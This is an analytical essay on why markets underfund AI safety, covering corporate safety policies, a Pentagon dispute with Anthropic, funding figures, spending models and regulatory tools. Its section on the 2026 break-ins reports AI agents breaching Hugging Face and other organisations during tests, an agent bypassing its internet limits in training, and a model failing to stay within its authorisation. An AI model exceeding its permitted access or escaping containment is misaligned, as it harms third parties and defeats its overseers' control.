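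Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, think the old promise was always weaker than it looked. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of danger without equivalent ones. Many people missed this, and Anthropic did not correct them. But Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if its rivals were lax, and it now starts from looser ones, which it will tighten if its rivals are strict or if it has a clear lead.

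Williams and Freund were hostile to the change at first but came to view it more favourably. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards, and Williams and Freund would rather the company openly back away from a promise than leave in place one it would not have kept. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring a model dangerous, because doing so would have triggered expensive measures. But they worry that the 11 other companies with similar policies may weaken theirs too. They also list useful promises that Anthropic could have made on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys a very capable model. These would cost little, so competition does not explain why Anthropic left them out.

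Another possible explanation is that Anthropic changed the policy to appeal to investors. It has since raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and confidentially submitted a draft of the paperwork for selling shares to the public. Investors would presumably pay less for a company that might have to stop developing its main product. This gives Anthropic a motive, but it doesn't prove that the motive changed the policy, and Kaplan's argument would apply equally to a company with no investors.

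Anthropic had not yet had to pause under the pledge, so dropping it saved the company a future cost. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept the pledge, people outside the company bear most of the extra risk. They have lost much less if Anthropic is right that its rivals would have gone ahead anyway.

### Two limits the Pentagon would not accept

Two days after the new policy took effect, Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of Defense, a customer that could punish it. Anthropic had been eager to supply the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says the company was the first developer of frontier models to put them on the government's classified networks. It also signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing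 In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*).

That September the department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. By late February 2026 the government was threatening to cancel the contract and take other drastic steps. Amodei replied that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand, Fortune (2026) reported.

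The government carried out its threat in letters dated 3 March, making Anthropic the first American company it had designated a supply chain risk, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The label bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, so Anthropic stood to lose far more than its own contract. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic puts the damage at billions of dollars in lost business. A company suing the government has a reason to estimate high, but even $1 billion would be five times the value of the contract. Contractors that had built Claude into their own systems also face the cost of finding and removing it.

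The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company on one of the laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judge found the designation invalid under that law and found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its public statements. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal.

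A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation. The law behind that designation covers manipulation by "any person", whereas the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system. The majority held that the government didn't need to show malice. It also found that the government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

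Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

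The courts disagree about whether the government acted because Anthropic kept the two limits or because it defended them in public, but Anthropic lost business either way. The government, as the customer, had asked for fewer restrictions and had threatened a penalty in advance. The people the limits protect, such as someone whose messages the government might collect, pay Anthropic nothing. The dispute is therefore the best evidence against the view that safety only serves to increase sales.

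Anthropic may have gained from refusing, by pleasing other customers and keeping employees who would have left if it had given in. Amodei argued that today's AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and a weapon that killed the wrong people would damage the reputation of whoever supplied the model. These benefits would have to be worth billions to make the refusal profitable. Anthropic may also have thought the government was bluffing, since no American company had ever received the label, but it kept its position after receiving it.

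The refusal covered only two uses, and it protects people only if the department can't get the same service elsewhere. If another developer accepts the terms, Anthropic bears the cost and the surveillance can go ahead.

The appeals court's reasoning may also discourage other developers from taking such a stand. The court counted it against Anthropic that the company had trained the model and could in theory update it, and cited occasions when Claude had supposedly refused the government's requests. A developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks therefore risks losing government business. The law has made it expensive to protect outsiders in this case, whereas with Grok it made harming them expensive. When the same court declined in April to suspend the label, it weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during a war, MeriTalk reports. As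 the court described it, that comparison did not include the people the limits were meant to protect.

### Pauses after the break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during what was supposed to be an isolated test of their hacking skills. AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026) cites a report that nearly 700 agents coordinated the attack. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

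Both developers then stopped some of their work. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the training that prepared its latest models for release, Fortune reported on 18 August. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted hacking tests run with outside groups and paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both companies arranged for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to review the incidents, Fortune (2026) reports.

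On 20 September an OpenAI agent bypassed the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use of them that involved outside tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. By mid-October Anthropic had also disclosed new misbehaviour by its models, some of it on government websites.

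OpenAI also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

These decisions were expensive, but a company that cared only about profit might have made them too. If a new model would bring in $10 billion a year, delaying it by two weeks would cost about $385 million. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If another break-in lowered that valuation by 2%, the loss would be $28 billion. On these figures, the delay would be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of such a loss by one and a half percentage points.

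Legal risk also gives companies a reason to make their agents safer. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim with lawyers, whereas a careless chatbot might do a little harm to each of many people. A US senator opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. Customers also dislike agents that exceed their instructions. A bank that asks an agent to update one client's address doesn't want it looking through other clients' accounts, so GPT-6.1 Astra's fault would have made it a worse product as well as a more dangerous one.

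Commercial quality explains the training pauses less well, since customers never see a model in training. But some of the intrusions began during training, so concern about liability could explain the pauses. Staff may also have influenced the decision. Some people in the industry credited an open letter that leading researchers at both companies had signed. A commentator known as Roon, whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but wrote that next time the companies should act "proactively", before any loss of control.

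His complaint shows the main limit of this evidence. The pauses show that developers will delay profitable work after a serious incident with known victims, but not that a warning alone would lead a developer to do so when no outsider has been hurt and rivals are still working. Hugging Face and the other organisations had already been harmed by the time of the first pauses.

### The appeal to slow down together

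The open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of frontier models if necessary. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Fortune reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies within hours of its publication.

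Amodei developed the idea on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and working towards cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that developers needed to slow down and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, but neither company promised to slow down on its own.

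Leaders of AI companies have described facing the same problem as the racing teams. By February, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor.

Critics can object that the appeal serves the companies making it. An industry-wide slowdown would protect the leaders from competitors who are catching up. Large companies can also afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones, so new rules might keep small rivals out. A company's warning that its own product could be too powerful is good advertising, especially before a share sale. A company that says only governments can solve the problem also has an excuse for doing less in the meantime, as Anthropic did when it turned some of its own commitments into recommendations for the industry.

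Much of this is probably true, but it doesn't make the companies wrong about the problem. A fishing company that asks for limits on everyone's catch may hope to protect its profits, and the fish may still be running out. Careful companies also want common rules, so that they don't lose business by being careful. Signing a letter that asks for such rules therefore doesn't show whether a company is sincere or cynical. Self-interest affects the other side as well. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was trying to catch up with the leaders, implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

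Anthropic's policy recommends that rules spare smaller developers unnecessary work, which suggests that the company isn't trying to keep them out of the market. Amodei wants regulation to cover every American developer of frontier models, including Anthropic, although the Trump administration prefers fewer restrictions and has already shown that it can hurt the company. However, Williams and Freund think Anthropic has campaigned for stronger rules less actively than its own argument requires. A company that believes only regulation can solve the collective problem should be willing to spend money and give up political favour to get it.

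## What can supply the safety that markets leave out?

Governments and donors can pay for safety work that no customer will buy. Lawmakers can also change the rules so that neglecting this work costs a company money. Both remedies aim to protect people who are not part of the sale, such as a classmate shown in a faked photograph or anyone an engineered pandemic would reach. Direct payment suits research, but getting a careless developer to act on the findings takes a rule or the threat of a lawsuit.

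### Who pays now

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release and does its own safety research. The British science and technology ministry (DSIT, 2025) gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2030, enough to maintain its existing work. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million but did not say how many years the money would cover (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). It also set aside £40 million for a new unit to investigate rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

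AISI also leads a fund that pays outside researchers to work on making AI systems behave as people intend. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that more than 800 teams applied. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025 with about $30 million from donors. LawZero wants its "Scientist AI" to explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own, so that it can help judge whether another system's plans are dangerous. This is a form of safety by design, on which the leading companies have published very little.

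The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill in Congress would raise this to $20 million a year, and that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs about $100 million. Nobody in the government or at the companies has to listen to CAISI, and in June the Trump administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. An unpublished assessment may still help officials, but buyers and outside researchers can't use it, even though taxpayers funded it.

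Private donors provide far more than these institutes. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose giving adds up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough, since two funders have no figure for 2025 and some money that funders give through one another is counted twice. The largest item for 2026, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, also covers catastrophic risks other than AI. The money supports research, training, policy work and new organisations. For example, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, secured more than $30 million in commitments from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

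This philanthropic funding depends on very few people. Coefficient accounts for over half of the expected total and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz also gives to two other funds on the list. The second-largest funder, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it can give more when the company does well. It described $130 million of grants in June but had not published a list of them by November.

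In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a shared AI Safety Fund through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. They and several philanthropists put in just over $10 million. A shared fund is a sensible way to address free riding among companies, but this one was small, equal to four days of Coefficient's giving at its 2026 rate.

| Funder | Amount | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
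| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025/26 | Testing models, research and technical standards |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million in its first round | Outside research on alignment |
| CAISI, United States | $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Testing models and technical standards |
| 13 philanthropic funders | About $570 million in 2025 | Research, training, policy and new organisations |
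| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | Just over $10 million in 2023 | Independent safety research |

The philanthropic total and the budgets of the British and American institutes come to about $660 million for 2025. Anthropic alone had operating expenses of more than $12 billion that year, according to The AZB's news report *UK Announces £600 Million AI Security and Biosecurity Funding Package*. That is about 18 times as much. The first figure includes some work on risks other than AI and leaves out smaller donors and institutes. The second covers all of Anthropic's operations, including its own safety research. The comparison shows how little outsiders have to spend relative to a single developer, but the report gives no breakdown of Anthropic's expenses.

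### How much would be enough?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones treats the danger that AI will kill everyone like any other risk of death. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Jones points out that, at that value, sparing one person a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of GDP.

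Spending may remove only part of the risk, so Jones multiplies three numbers:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here s is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk, η is how strongly the risk responds to spending, δ is the chance of catastrophe, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. If η is 0.01, spending 1% more reduces the risk by 0.01%. With values that Jones considers cautious (0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V), the product is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

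His full model lets these numbers change as spending rises. In the baseline, the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, and would happen after ten years. Half of that risk is beyond anyone's power to remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest, and a second year's GDP would remove half of what then remained. The model recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This ignores future generations entirely. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

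| Change to the baseline | Recommended share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk can be removed | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the runs it was at least 1%, and in 33% it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

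These percentages are hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of a life, which is 180 years of income. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years uses up 1.58 years of income, but reducing the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only 0.6 years. The equations appear to count ten years of spending as if they were one. If all ten years count, the baseline assumptions justify no spending at all. Raising the risk from 1% to 5%, with the other assumptions unchanged, would justify spending about 8% of GDP a year. Many experts would not find 5% far-fetched, since the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But with all ten years counted, his recommendations require a much higher risk than the 1% he started from, or much more effective spending.

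The value of a life still makes a strong case for spending more than donors and governments do now. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Another $2 billion would roughly double the expected spending for 2026, and it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance that everyone dies by one in 1.7 million. The first few billions could plausibly achieve that because they can go to the most promising projects, but nobody knows whether the hundredth billion would do as much good.

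Jones puts the minimum at 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, in an interview with Gilson (2026). That is about 160 times what the donors and the two institutes expected to spend in 2026. Even if companies' own safety budgets added $10 billion, the total would be about 4% of Jones's minimum. There aren't enough safety researchers to absorb $310 billion, but reducing a risk can also mean giving up output. Jones draws a comparison with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, largely by cutting back their normal activity, in the face of a death rate of about 0.3%. Developing AI more slowly would also mean giving up output.

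Growiec and Prettner's figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is even larger. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the danger, even if the risk is as low as Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, believes. But in their comparison, the payment removes the danger completely and leaves people with an extremely prosperous future. The result is therefore an upper limit on what safety could be worth and doesn't show how much safety the money would buy.

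### Does public money replace company money?

A government grant achieves little if it pays for work that companies would have done anyway. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research money attracts two pounds of private money on average, but the estimate covers research of every kind. Companies have a reason to add their own money to much of that research because it leads to products, and they have less reason to do so for safety research whose benefits go to outsiders.

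The $20 million study in the earlier example would mostly benefit outsiders, but it would also save developers $10 million. If the developers cooperate, they will contribute up to that amount, so a grant of slightly more than $10 million is enough to get the study done. A government that pays the full $20 million gets the same study but covers costs the developers would have been willing to share. If the developers can't agree on how to split the cost, the full grant doesn't replace any private spending and is still well worth its cost.

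Public money is most likely to replace company money on problems that customers notice, such as invented facts and leaked files, and least likely to do so on topics that companies neglect. The Alignment Project funded LawZero's work on safety by design, which no company was likely to pay for. That grant is much easier to defend than one to make customer-service chatbots more accurate would be.

Companies have also given money to the Alignment Project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the other supporters. OpenAI's contribution may not have increased total spending on safety, because the company could have taken the money from its own safety budget. Even if it did, independent researchers now decide how to use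 the money, and the public is more likely to see the results.

Contributions in kind need similar care. Britain is spending £100 million on a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, since developers normally charge more for an answer than the computing costs them. The laboratory's scientists will also get used to the companies' models, which may help later sales.

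Better safety methods can also change how developers behave. Suppose a publicly funded method halves the danger of each new model, and developers respond by releasing models twice as often. The public would have paid for the method but face about the same danger as before, while developers would get the benefit as faster releases. This doesn't make the research useless, but it is a reason to combine grants with limits on the risks developers may take.

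### Safety as a business

Some advocates of safety research want companies that sell safety products to do more of it. Governments and philanthropists have begun to help. The Alignment Project offers venture capital as well as grants. The British government has added £60 million to a scheme that buys new technology, including tools for checking whether AI systems are secure. Coefficient Giving invests in some for-profit companies that work on AI and biosecurity. By default, it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to avoid having a financial interest in the policies it supports.

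Supporters of safety start-ups argue that sales help show whether other people value the work. A start-up whose product nobody wants soon runs out of money, whereas a research group funded by grants can spend years on a problem that matters to nobody else. Start-ups can also offer employees shares and raise venture capital, which is far more plentiful than philanthropic money. They can put safety tools in the banks, hospitals and factories where people use AI, which a research team inside a frontier developer cannot easily do. Once a tool is on sale, a regulator can more reasonably require companies to use it.

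Sceptics reply that such companies tend to abandon their original purpose. Customers pay for their own protection and investors want growth, so a start-up founded to prevent catastrophes may end up selling ordinary security products, such as spam filters. It may also keep its best findings secret. The usual example is Anthropic, which began as a safety company and now competes to build the most capable models. Its defenders answer that success gave it the influence to resist the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. A single example can't settle the argument, especially when people disagree about whether Anthropic has made AI safer.

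Whether a start-up can keep serving its original purpose depends largely on who buys its product. A company that detects leaked account numbers has thousands of possible customers, all of whom want it to do the job well. A company that tests whether models could help someone make a virus can sell only to a handful of developers, who may not want the test or may prefer a more lenient tester. That company needs a law that requires the test, and probably another that stops it from being lenient with its clients.

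### Matching the rule to the failure

Markets leave out safety for several reasons, and a rule that addresses one may do nothing about another. The table lists a tool for each reason, with an example that governments had adopted by December 2026.

| Why the market fails | Tool | Example | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people bear the harm | Liability | The EU's revised product liability rules | Injured people, including those who bought nothing |
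| Buyers can't see the risk | Audits and disclosure | Illinois SB 315, California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Buyers, and the public if someone acts on the findings |
| Rivals put one another under pressure | Minimum standards | The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Deployers and the public |
| Rivals can use a discovery free of charge | Subsidies | The Alignment Project | Everyone who benefits from the research |

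**Liability** makes a company pay for harm that others would otherwise bear. In the earlier example of a developer choosing its safety budget, raising the developer's share of the harm from 4% to 25% cut the total cost to society by more than half.

The European Union's revised product liability rules cover products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim compensation from the maker without proving that it was careless. If the technology's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume that there was one.

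The claimant doesn't have to be a customer, so the rules help third parties. But they cover only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, and damage to property or data. The classmate in the faked photograph would have to show that the product was defective and that she had suffered a medically recognised psychological injury, since humiliation would not be enough. Liability is weakest against the largest disasters, because a bankrupt company can't pay its victims and no court would be left after a catastrophe that killed everyone. It may also discourage companies from looking for faults that victims could cite in court.

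**Audits** can reduce that last problem by requiring somebody to look. An auditor with access to the developer's records and systems is also more likely to find what a buyer's ordinary trial misses, such as the bank's very rare leak, and one audit can inform every buyer. A $2 million audit of a model with 1,000 deployers would cost $2,000 per deployer, but no single deployer would pay for all of it.

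Illinois SB 315 requires large frontier developers to submit to independent audits. In California, SB 813 provides for independent organisations to verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 regulates the auditors. Regulating auditors matters because a developer that hires and pays its own auditor has some power over the result. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to many bad investments while taking fees from the banks that sold them.

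An audit protects outsiders only if someone acts on its findings. Many customers will keep using a model that harms only outsiders, so a regulator or a court has to put pressure on the developer.

**Minimum standards** protect a careful developer from losing business to a careless one. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required all developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training data. Most must also tell deployers what the model can and can't do. The first two duties mainly help authors and artists, and the third helps deployers and, through them, their users.

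To protect the public, developers of the most powerful models must also test them with hostile inputs, assess and reduce risks to society, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add others.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If that company could earn an extra €385 million by skipping tests and releasing a model two weeks early, breaking the rule would pay unless the chance of receiving the full fine was more than 64%. A high maximum fine is therefore not enough if developers doubt that the Commission will find out and act.

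The effect of a safety standard also depends on whom it binds. In a model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak standard that applies only to deployers can make products less safe, though Tsoy's model shows no such effect. The EU's duties partly avoid this risk because they start with the developer.

President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety, but the Associated Press and others reported that the accord was voluntary, so outsiders cannot enforce it. It may reassure companies that are willing to match their rivals' precautions, but it does little to stop a company that would gain by breaking it.

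**Subsidies** pay for knowledge that companies won't fund because their rivals would benefit from it too. Jones suggests funding safety research with a tax on GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Companies that use more computing would pay more, but computing is a very rough measure of how much danger they create. A hospital that analyses scans would pay the same rate as a developer that skips its tests. The tax can raise money for research and slow the whole industry a little, but it gives no company a reason to be more careful than its rivals.

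### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends rules to its own advantage. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

The economic basis of the charge is sound. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 25% of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Whether safety requirements keep small rivals out is easier to examine than whether Anthropic wants them to.

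Jagadeesan and colleagues show in *Safety vs. Performance* (2024) how they can have the opposite effect. In their model, a company trains on a mixture of examples. A share α of them teaches the model to be useful, and the rest teach it to be safe. The two goals conflict, and L measures by how much. For a company with unlimited data, the model falls short of perfect usefulness by (1 − α)²L and of perfect safety by α²L. The company wants a useful model, but it will damage its reputation if the shortfall in safety is greater than some limit τ. It therefore raises α until it reaches that limit, which leaves a shortfall in usefulness of

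(√L − √τ)².

Suppose L is 100 and the public holds a famous developer to a limit of 25. The developer has to use half its examples for safety, and its model falls 25 points short of perfect usefulness however much data it has. A newcomer that attracts less attention might be held to a limit of 64. With unlimited data, its model would fall only 4 points short. Having less data makes the newcomer's model worse, but it can lose about 21 points this way before its product is less useful than the famous developer's. The newcomer can therefore enter the market with far less data than the famous developer has.

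This counts against the idea that safety requirements always help the leaders. But the newcomer succeeds by being less safe, so the added competition can harm people. The result also depends on the two companies facing different limits. If a law holds both to a limit of 25, the newcomer loses its advantage and needs as much data as the leader to make an equally useful model. The cost of audits and lawyers, which the analysis leaves out, then makes the newcomer's position worse. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against uniform rules than against rules that apply only to the largest developers.

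Lawmakers have mostly chosen the second kind. The strictest EU duties apply to models that take enormous computing power to train, and Illinois SB 315 applies to large frontier developers. Neither applies to a start-up that builds a travel assistant on another company's model. These rules put most of the burden on Anthropic and its closest rivals, so they are a poor way to protect those companies from competition. However, a challenger would face the same duties just as it began to catch up.

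The exemption for small developers becomes riskier as training methods improve, because companies can build equally capable models with less computing. A small developer may one day build a dangerous model without reaching the limit. If the rules didn't cover that developer, everyone's safety would again depend on the least careful developer. A limit based on what a model can do would protect outsiders better, but somebody has to test each model, and a small company may struggle to pay for that. A public institute could do the first test for free, which would remove much of the cost that Sacks objects to without leaving dangerous models unchecked.
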